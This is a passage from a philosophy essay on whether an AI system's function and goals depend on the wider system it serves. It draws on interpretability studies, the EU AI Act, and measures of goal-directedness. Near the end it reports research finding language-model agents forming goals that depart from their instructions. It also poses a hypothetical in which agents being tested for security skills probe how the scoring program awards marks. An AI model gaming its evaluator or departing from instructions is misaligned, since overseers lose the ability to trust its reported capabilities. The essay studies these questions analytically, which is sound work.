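On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

The second step answers an objection by Hurshman, who argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. According to the paper, forming plates was therefore the minerals'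 function.

The example shows that people can give a part a function without knowing that the part exists. It doesn't count against historical accounts, though, since Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted. If so, selection also gives the minerals their function.

The definition for components is close to Cummins's, except that somebody has to want the capacity that the component helps to explain. The paper claims this as an advantage because the system is then supposed to do something, so a part that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning. This works for a part that normally contributes and fails on one occasion. But a part that has never contributed has no deployment function by this definition, so it cannot malfunction. Cummins's account had the same difficulty with the seized robot. The difficulty is perhaps less pressing for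 networks than for robots, because weights do not deteriorate and most failures are occasional.

#### The argument from interpretability

The paper's main argument is about *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Interpretability researchers want to predict when models will fail, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better, so they usually judge success by the tasks people now use a model for. If the tax agency asks engineers to find out why the agent gives wrong dates, the engineers will count a wrong date as an error whether or not training rewarded it. The paper concludes that an account of what internal states represent should use the same standard.

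The right way to score an experiment can depend on whether a model's function comes from its training history or its deployment. In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed this activity away from a city's true position, the models got worse at saying which country the city was in. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* objects to scoring the answers by whether they were true. Both models had learned only by predicting text, so on a historical account Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were. On the deployment account, scoring for truth was right, because the researchers were using the models to answer questions about geography.

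#### Two historical replies

Someone who thinks function depends on history can answer that in training, as in natural selection, a disposition persists because of its past effects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* takes this view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts both evolution and learning from feedback among the processes that can set a standard of success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also holds that internal states can acquire content through feedback, without biological evolution.

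A model's training history also helps with the aims that the deployment account invokes. A model that has learned only what people write about capitals will go wrong when a capital moves, regardless of who deploys it or why. Engineers who want to predict this failure need to know what training rewarded, because the deployment determines only that it counts as a failure.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, doubts that the comparison with natural selection holds. Theories that base meaning on selection became credible through their application to animals that had to feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that they lose explanatory force when the selection is for adequate language. This is a serious objection to the claim that a model's states are about deadlines or cities. It is a weaker objection to historical functions in general, since selection for adequate language could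 still make producing such language the model's function.

The other reply is that a deployment can change overnight while the network stays the same. Suppose that on Monday the agency stops using the agent for letters and has it play a badly informed taxpayer in a course for new clerks. Giving the wrong deadline is now a success. On the deployment account, a state whose function on Friday was to carry information about the real deadline may now have the function of carrying information about what taxpayers wrongly believe. A researcher who had mapped the network on Friday would have to relabel the state, although its causes and effects are the same. Many customers can also use one network at the same time, so the same state could have several contents at once.

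A defender of deployment functions can accept this. Dennett said much the same about the coin acceptor, whose internal state took on a different meaning in Panama. But the definition includes what people design, deploy *or* use a system for, without ranking these purposes. In the tax agency, the intentions of the developer, the managers and the caseworkers could each give the same state a different function.

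The argument from interpretability therefore supports using deployment functions to decide which outputs are errors, but not to describe what a network carries from one job to the next. A description that stays the same when the job changes is more useful for that. The two accounts would agree more often if the agency retrained the network every night on the caseworkers' corrections, because the network's training history would then soon match its use.

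### What a component does when the task changes

Interpretability researchers also assign roles to single components. Each layer of a typical language model contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attach an adjustable gate to each head's output and measure how this affects the model's performance on a task. They class the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant. These classes are relative to the task, and they found that a head's role also depends on the other heads.

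*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same components can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another. Switching off one head, L11.H4, lowers the score a model gives the correct answer when it has to find a word's opposite, but has little effect on its answers about countries' capitals.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested what changes inside a network when only the task changes. Each of their prompts states whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. They ask the network either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. If the first two arrows are present and the third is absent, the correct answer is "true" to the first question and "false" to the second, although the facts and the weights are the same.

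Mohapatra and Bassett chose three heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later site in the network. They shifted a head's output slightly in each direction and measured how strongly the later parts responded. The pattern of influence changed with the instruction in all five models they tested. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 for the path question to 0.0238 for the direct question. Its influence on H2 went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

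These two prompts still contain different words, so Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the text. They used two simpler instructions, to report either the first fact or the second. They computed the average difference in a model's early internal activity between the two instructions, then added it to the model's activity while it processed a prompt with the first instruction. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit switched which fact the model read. The same heads responded more to the second fact, and their influence on later parts of the model moved towards the pattern for that task.

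If a head's effect on later parts depends on the task, measurements from the current task should predict that effect better than an average over both tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this by predicting how H3 would respond to a separate change in H2. Using measurements from the current task reduced the squared error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen, so the size of the effect seems to vary considerably between models.

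The experiment rules out a simple description such as "this head reads the first fact". The head has the same training history and weights under both tasks, but which fact it follows and what its output does later depend on the task. On Cummins's account, the head has a different function relative to each task.

A historical theorist can reply that training selected the head for one general job, such as picking out whichever fact the task requires. Likewise, the robot went to room 214 or room 310 depending on the label, and nobody would say its function changed with each delivery. This reply is plausible for heads that switch between facts, but it is harder to apply to a head that helps with one task and hinders another, unless someone finds a single job that explains both effects.

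Even a general function of this kind depends on the network the attention head belongs to. If an engineer copied a head from Gemma into Qwen without changing its weights, the head would receive numbers that Qwen's other parts use differently, and would presumably contribute nothing useful.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

A regulator who has to approve an AI system before its sale cannot observe its role in an office, so the European Union's AI Act relies on what the provider declares. The Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in the documentation (quoted in Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*).

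The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. A system can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes uses in education, law enforcement, border control and access to essential services.

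Suppose a company sells two products based on the same network. It specifies that one is for drafting letters about filing deadlines and the other is for assessing who qualifies for housing benefit. The second would presumably count as high-risk because it affects access to an essential public service, while the first probably would not. The two products could have identical weights, so the Act in effect accepts that intrinsic facts about a thing do not determine what it is for.

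The Act initially relies on the provider's specification rather than the system's present role, although the specification describes the setting in which the system is to work. The Act therefore does not necessarily accept the relational claim. Its approach is close to the view that a designer's intention determines function, or to Houkes and Vermaas's use plans. Relying on the specification is also practical, because a product that nobody has bought yet has no role in any organisation.

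Changing the purpose of a high-risk system can make it a new system in law. The provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If someone later changes the intended purpose in a way that this assessment did not foresee, the system needs a new assessment, even if its weights are the same. Retraining does not make it a new system if the provider planned the retraining and included it in the original assessment, even if it changes every weight.

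Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same. He imagines a vendor that offers two face-recognition systems for airport border control. Both use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities say speed makes no difference where passengers queue anyway, so the systems are the same for the intended use. The vendor says its improvements make the faster one a different product. The same problem arises when a serious fault appears in one system and the authorities have to decide which others to withdraw.

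Purpose alone may also not settle whether a system has stayed the same over time. In another of Ferrario's cases, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and changes its fairness rules and the explanations it gives. The hospital's engineers make further changes. The system still sorts patients with stable accuracy, but many clinicians think it has become a different system and should be assessed again.

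Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same if they match in three respects:

- their *techno-function*, meaning the technical task that their makers designed them for;
- the requirements that they have to meet in their context, such as accuracy, fairness and safety; and
- how well they meet these requirements overall.

Under this test, the new fairness rules and explanations make the hospital's system a different one, unless the provider had planned for them. The airport systems can be the same if speed is a requirement for both and they reach the same overall level. The test makes the reasons for such decisions explicit, but somebody still has to choose the requirements and their weights. Ferrario accepts that this choice depends on the context and the designer.

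Products like ChatGPT are the hardest case. Ferrario defines their techno-function as generating text from prompts, but people use them to answer questions, automate work or find comfort, and a user may treat one as a therapist. The letter-writing agent and the benefits assessor share this techno-function, so it cannot explain why they belong in different risk classes. Ferrario recommends that providers also document these practical and social functions, test for them, and list unintended uses. He also warns that providers may exploit vague rules to avoid a costly new assessment. If a company could state its product's purpose as "assisting with office work", the agency could switch the product from drafting letters to judging claims without departing from that purpose.

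## Whether an AI system's goals are relative in the same way

If the tax agency stops using its language model to draft letters and starts using it to judge housing benefit claims, most accounts imply that the model's function changes. This doesn't necessarily mean that its goals change too.

1. A thing's function is relative to a containing system.
2. Goals are like functions, since both are ends that we ascribe to a thing.
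3. Therefore a thing's goals are relative to a containing system.

Premise 2 is too weak to support the conclusion. The mail robots in the three agencies have different functions but the same goal, since all of them steer towards the room on the label. Machines can therefore differ in function without differing in goal, and anyone who thinks goals are relative needs an argument about goals themselves.

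If an AI system's goals depend on the wider system it serves, as a machine's function may, engineers who learn what a model pursues in a test have no reason to expect it to pursue the same thing elsewhere.

### Four choices behind the word "agent"

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the best case for relativity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work on reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding some of its actions. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and take four conditions for it from Barandiaran and colleagues. In Abel and colleagues' view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

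- **A boundary.** An agent is separate from its surroundings, but there are often several places to draw the line. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Engineers can likewise treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. The choice affects more than the wording, because the best strategy available to the agent can change with the boundary.
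- **A source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls to a wrecking ball does not knock itself over. Drawing this distinction in general requires a model of what causes what. Kenton and colleagues, who propose a test for finding agents in such models in *Discovering Agents* (2022), say that the result is relative to the choice of variables.
- **A goal.** Any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour at all, since no action earns more than another. Dismissing such goals as empty takes a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help with prediction.
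- **Adaptivity.** An agent's inputs influence what it does. A program that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive in one sense, because its output varies with its input. In another sense it isn't, because it never changes how it responds.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to choose. Some choices are better than others. Someone who says that the rock wants to convince people can predict nothing that they couldn't already predict from gravity and friction. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, but suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. They also say that their argument is so far purely philosophical, without a formal proof.

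A reference frame is also different from a containing system. When the mail robot moves from the tax agency to the front office, its containing system changes, but an engineer can still draw the boundary at the casing and use the same variables. Two engineers in one mail room may also use different frames for the same robot. So even if Abel and colleagues are right that goals are relative to a way of describing the system, it doesn't follow that a machine's goals change when its containing system does.

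### The robot that shoots at blue

The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is mainly about whether a robot has a goal. The robot, which could be a surgical device or a weapon, moves forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. An observer would say it is trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

Yvain, the essay's author, then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot keeps firing at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. If somebody covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot fires at yellow things and does nothing about the lens. A human-level intelligence in a side module would understand this, but the program would carry on as before. The goal belonged to the people who built the robot, and Yvain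 concludes that the robot itself is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

Yvain says that calling the robot a blue-minimiser was a mistake from the start, and the hologram shows why. He does not say that the robot had the goal in the first room and lost it in the second, as a courier might become a decoy. The example may look like support for relativity, because the robot reduces blue only in the kind of place it was built for and the goal turns out to lie in a wider system. But Yvain's verdict assumes that if the robot had the goal, it would keep the goal from one room to the next.

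One could try to defend the idea that the robot has a goal by rewording the goal as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Yvain compares this to overfitting a curve. Each exception makes the supposed goal more like a copy of the program, until mentioning a goal adds nothing to a description of the program itself.

A commenter on the essay suggests a more general criterion, under which an outcome is one of a system's goals to the extent that the system's action can be explained by its effect on that outcome. Reducing blue is not the robot's goal by this criterion, since the robot would fire at the hologram whether or not firing reduced the amount of blue.

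### Wanting and planning

Yvain knows the robot's program, but other observers may see only behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so an observer cannot identify the reward function from behaviour alone.

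For a robot that always brings letters to the right person, the possibilities include these three:

- It wants the letters to arrive, and it chooses the best means.
- It wants the letters to go astray, and it always chooses the worst means.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions whatever it wants.

All three predict the same actions in every building, so further observation cannot distinguish between them. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

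They find that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, much as in Wentworth's test for purpose. The second explanation is about as short as the first, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. The third is close to the shortest possible, because it contains little more than the behaviour itself.

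The explanation that people would find sensible is probably longer. It has to record exactly how the agent goes wrong, and human errors are complicated. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Working out what shoppers want requires deciding how much of each purchase to attribute to this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and their arguments for this are mostly informal.

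They conclude that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions* about what agents tend to want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot provide. People often agree about one another's aims, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

The result concerns only behaviour, and engineers usually know more about a machine than how it behaves. The mail robot's software shows that it looks for a short route and takes it, which rules out a planner that always chooses the worst means. A trained network is harder to read. Even so, the result doesn't make goals relative to a containing system, since the same three explanations fit the robot's behaviour in every building.

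### Moving the robot to a new building

The case against treating an AI system's goals as relative is that we can identify a goal by what the system keeps doing when its surroundings change. If so, we can test claims about a system's goal by changing its surroundings.

Imagine that the tax agency buys a newer mail robot, whose makers trained it by reward instead of programming its routes. No line of its code specifies where it is trying to go. It takes letters marked "R. Adler, room 12" to room 12, where Adler sits, and a scanner beside her door logs each delivery. The robot's goal might be to reach the addressee, to reach room 12 or to get the delivery logged.

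In this office, all three hypotheses predict that the robot will drive to room 12. Someone who starts by giving each a probability of one third will still give each one third after a thousand deliveries, because an observation favours a hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the others.

The agency then moves. In the new building, Adler sits in room 30, room 12 is a stationery cupboard and the scanner is in the loading bay. Somebody gives the robot the new map and staff list, then puts a letter with the old label on its tray. Each hypothesis now predicts a different trip with probability 0.9 and, to allow for mistakes, gives each of the other two trips a probability of 0.05. The robot drives to room 30, and again the next day.

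| Hypothesis | Predicted trip | At the start | After one trip to room 30 | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the addressee | Room 30 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reach room 12 | Stationery cupboard | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Get the delivery logged | Loading bay | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Each figure is the hypothesis's probability before the trip times the probability it gave to the observed trip, divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses. Two trips in the new building therefore provide more evidence about which hypothesis is true than a thousand trips in the old one.

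The calculation depends on the figure of 0.9, which reflects an assumption about the planner. If the robot may be clumsy, so that each hypothesis assigns a probability of only 0.5 to the trip it predicts and 0.25 to each of the others, the first hypothesis reaches only 0.67 after two trips. A fourth hypothesis, that the robot wants letters to go astray and always chooses the worst means, fits every trip to room 30 as well as the first does. If all four start out equally probable, these two each end up at almost one half, and no further trip will separate them. One has to assume from the start that such perversity is very unlikely, a modest assumption that people routinely make about one another.

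The robot also needs the new staff list. Without it, a robot trying to reach Adler would still go to room 12, because it last found her there.

The test shows why the duplication argument does not carry over to goals. Leaving chance aside, exact duplicates would act the same way in the same circumstances, so they would get the same result in every such test. If a system's goals depend only on how it would act across different circumstances, duplicates always have the same goals. The argument about function relied on duplicates that differ in function, as the courier and the decoy seemed to. That pair does not show a difference in goals, because both would drive to the same room.

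### What stays relative after the test

Moving a system to new surroundings requires deciding what moves with it. The robot's staff list might be stored on the agency's server. If somebody changes Adler's room on the list to room 40, the robot will go there. An engineer who counts the list as part of the surroundings will say that the robot still aims to reach Adler but has false information. Another, who counts it as part of the robot, may say that somebody has changed the robot's target. Abel and colleagues are right that the boundary is a choice, but what the robot does with each list does not depend on that choice.

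How we describe outcomes is also still a choice. "Addressee" and "room 12" are the agency's terms, and a trained robot may divide up the world differently. Wei Dai raises this problem in a comment on the blue-minimising robot. He imagines a robot that really does plan ahead to reduce blue but models the world as a flat grid of cells with colours of their own. The real world is not such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants in it. Another commenter answers that nobody needs to settle this, and that the robot certainly does not care. But to predict what the robot will do in a new place, we need to translate its goal into our terms, and several translations may fit its past behaviour.

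Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar point about a mouse running through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or staving off hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. They ask, for instance, whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece, and which part it would go for if somebody separated the cheese from its proteins.

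An experimenter could answer many of these questions by changing the maze, so they are less of an obstacle than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. But some descriptions of the goal will predict the same behavior however the maze is changed. "Reach the addressee" and "reach the person who looks like the photograph in the staff list" predict different behavior only if someone else in the building looks just like Adler. So the figure of 0.99 compares one hypothesis with two others, and is not the probability that "reach the addressee" describes the robot's goal exactly.

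Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that an agent's surroundings partly define its goal. A mouse can search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut going to the Evening Star is going to Venus even if she doesn't know it. Duplicate robots in two cities might carry letters to two different people called R. Adler. The robots have the same goal if it is described as reaching whoever the label names, but different goals if the description specifies the person. Dennett raised the same question about beliefs with his example of Jones, who moved to a planet of schmorses.

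In this way, goals do depend on surroundings, which makes them more like functions. But the robot's goal depends on what its search picks out, not on what anybody uses the robot for. If the front office filled every envelope with blank paper, the robot would still be trying to reach the same person.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to make such tests exact. *Discovering Agents*, which Ramana Kumar co-wrote, defines an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The blue-minimising robot is not an agent by this definition, because it would keep firing even if firing made things bluer. The method gives only a yes-or-no answer, and someone must first label by hand which variables in the causal model describe mechanisms.

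*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. It builds on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and measures how much it helps.

1. State a possible goal as a score for each outcome, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
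2. For each average score the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success.
3. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Measure how much better this prediction is than assuming that the mouse acts at random.

In their simplest example, the cheese is on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's move scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, where ln is the natural logarithm. Pure guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure also gives 0 for any goal that the system cannot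 affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance, but they keep the simpler measure. Making the score negative would assume that a system that regularly avoids an outcome is not trying to bring it about.

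A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues (2025) deal with this in language models by estimating a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculating the best it could do on a task with those abilities. They compare this with its actual performance to see how far it uses its abilities for the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such measure captures an objective property of a system. They point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. When two mice are in a maze with cheese, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires modelling what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that the numbers measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

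They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its weights. The second program did no better than chance.

These arguments show that goals are difficult to measure, not that they are a matter of opinion. In the maze without cheese, as in the agency's old building, the hypotheses make the same predictions, and the remedy is to try another maze. How well a model fits a system is a fact even if somebody had to choose the model, just as a robot's weight on the Moon is a fact. The experiment with networks is weak evidence because it used very simple networks and only their raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the second program may explain the result. An engineer could presumably have identified each network's task by running it on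 a few examples.

They propose putting AI agents into realistic simulations and observing how the agents' behaviour develops, without first listing possible goals. This resembles the mail robot test, except that nobody has to think of the three hypotheses in advance.

### Predictions about settings nobody has seen

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the method of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Summarizing his position, jbkjr (2021) writes in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. There is, however, a fact about how well the stance predicts the system for a given observer.

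Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this isn't enough for arguments about the risks of AI. People who make these arguments claim that an AI system will do something new and disastrous once deployed, usually because it will have the wrong goal. But if having a goal means only that the intentional stance predicts the system well, they still have to explain why the stance will keep working. So far, people have observed the system only in situations where humanity survived. Shah thinks the arguments need more, such as details of how the system works, trends in experimental results or knowledge of what training tends to produce.

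jbkjr replied that we can require an ascription of goals to predict behaviour in new settings too. An ascription that does so will probably have to reflect how the system works inside. On this view, the further evidence that Shah wants explains why an ascription succeeds, but does not replace the intentional stance as an account of what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this.

The blue-minimising robot shows why Shah's point matters. Its supposed goal predicted every shot in the first room, but the prediction failed in the next. The new mail robot has passed a better test, but only with letters and in two buildings. Nobody has seen what it would do if Adler retired. How an observer words its goal makes no difference to where it will go.

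Sociologists and anthropologists have defended a stronger form of relativity. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to something in their dealings with it, not a property of an AI model, and that one observer may give it where another does not. They warn that companies have an incentive to describe their models as increasingly agentic, because this shifts blame from the company to the model.

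The warning is reasonable, since who is responsible for a lost letter is a social question. But people also ascribe goals to predict what a machine will do, and those predictions can be wrong. Staff who believe the robot is trying to reach Adler will look for a missing letter at her desk. If the robot is really trying to reach room 12, they should look in the stationery cupboard, whatever status they have given the robot.

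### Aims that follow an assigned role

An operator can give a language model a new role by typing a sentence. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton say that the goals of today's AI agents are mostly set by the people who operate them. A passenger, for example, chooses a driverless car's destination, and the car works out how to get there. They add that agents need not get their goals from outside, since people and animals revise their own. Mohapatra and Bassett found that changing an instruction alters how parts of a network influence one another, which also fits the view that a system's aims depend on its role.

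For goals to be relative in the way functions may be, a model's aim would have to change with the wider system even when nothing about the change reached the model. A new instruction does reach the model. When the tax agency tells its model to play a badly informed taxpayer, the instruction becomes part of the model's input and changes its internal state. Two copies with different instructions are therefore not duplicates, just as two robots that have read different labels are not. But suppose the agency kept its instructions the same and secretly sent the drafts to a course for clerks instead of to taxpayers. On the deployment account, the model's function would change at once, although the model would go on writing the same letters.

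There is also evidence that a model's aims do not always follow its role. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Meinke and colleagues (2025), who examined the reasoning that language-model agents write down as they work and found that the agents can form goals that depart from their explicit instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard caution that it is uncertain how often this would happen outside such experiments, and that interpreting the written reasoning involves a good deal of subjective judgment.

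An agent's goal could also differ from its function during a test. Suppose a developer wants to know how well its agents can find security flaws in software, and uses a scoring program to grade their work. The logs later show that the agents spent most of their time working out how the program awards marks.

The developer is using these agents to find out what they can do, whereas the agents are trying to find out how they will be judged. It is less clear whether the agents' goal is relative to the test. It may concern only that scoring program, in which case it will disappear in any setting without it. Or the agents may have a general tendency to investigate whatever judges their work, which could also appear when the judge is a customer or a manager. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in the test, just as the three hypotheses about the mail robot did in the old building. To find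 out which is right, the developer would have to observe the agents in settings with a different judge or with none.

### Aims that belong to a whole

Some goals depend on a containing system much as functions do. A thermostat on a workbench is just a switch that closes when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. Connected to a heater, it keeps a room at about 20 degrees. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, it makes a cold room colder. The thermostat works the same way each time, so keeping the room at 20 degrees is a goal of the thermostat and the heater together.

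Chris Leong, another commenter on jbkjr's summary, gives the example of a metal ball that a magnet moves around. An observer might predict the ball very well by treating it as an agent, but the ball on its own isn't one.

Engineers can build AI agents whose parts resemble the thermostat. In the tax agency, a text file might contain the goal of clearing the backlog of letters. One model plans for any goal it receives, and other programs look up records and send messages. Only the whole assembly works towards a smaller backlog, because the file does nothing by itself and the planning model would plan just as well for the opposite goal. If a manager replaces the file with one about reducing complaints, the assembly pursues that goal instead, although the planning model hasn't changed.

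The planning model might still have an aim of its own. To find out, engineers could give it many unrelated goals and look for anything its plans have in common. If its plans for answering letters, arranging staff holidays and running the canteen all involve sending more decisions to the planning model, it may be pursuing a goal that isn't in any of the files. If the plans share no such pattern, the planning model probably contributes only an ability to plan, and the aims come from the files.

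A whole of this kind can also be part of a larger one. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The tax agency's managers move staff around until the backlog shrinks, so the agency pursues the goal of reducing the backlog even if its language model aims only to finish the letter it is working on. An auditor who watched the agency for a year would easily find this goal, even though another who tested the model alone would find no sign of it. Their findings would not conflict, because the auditors examined different systems.
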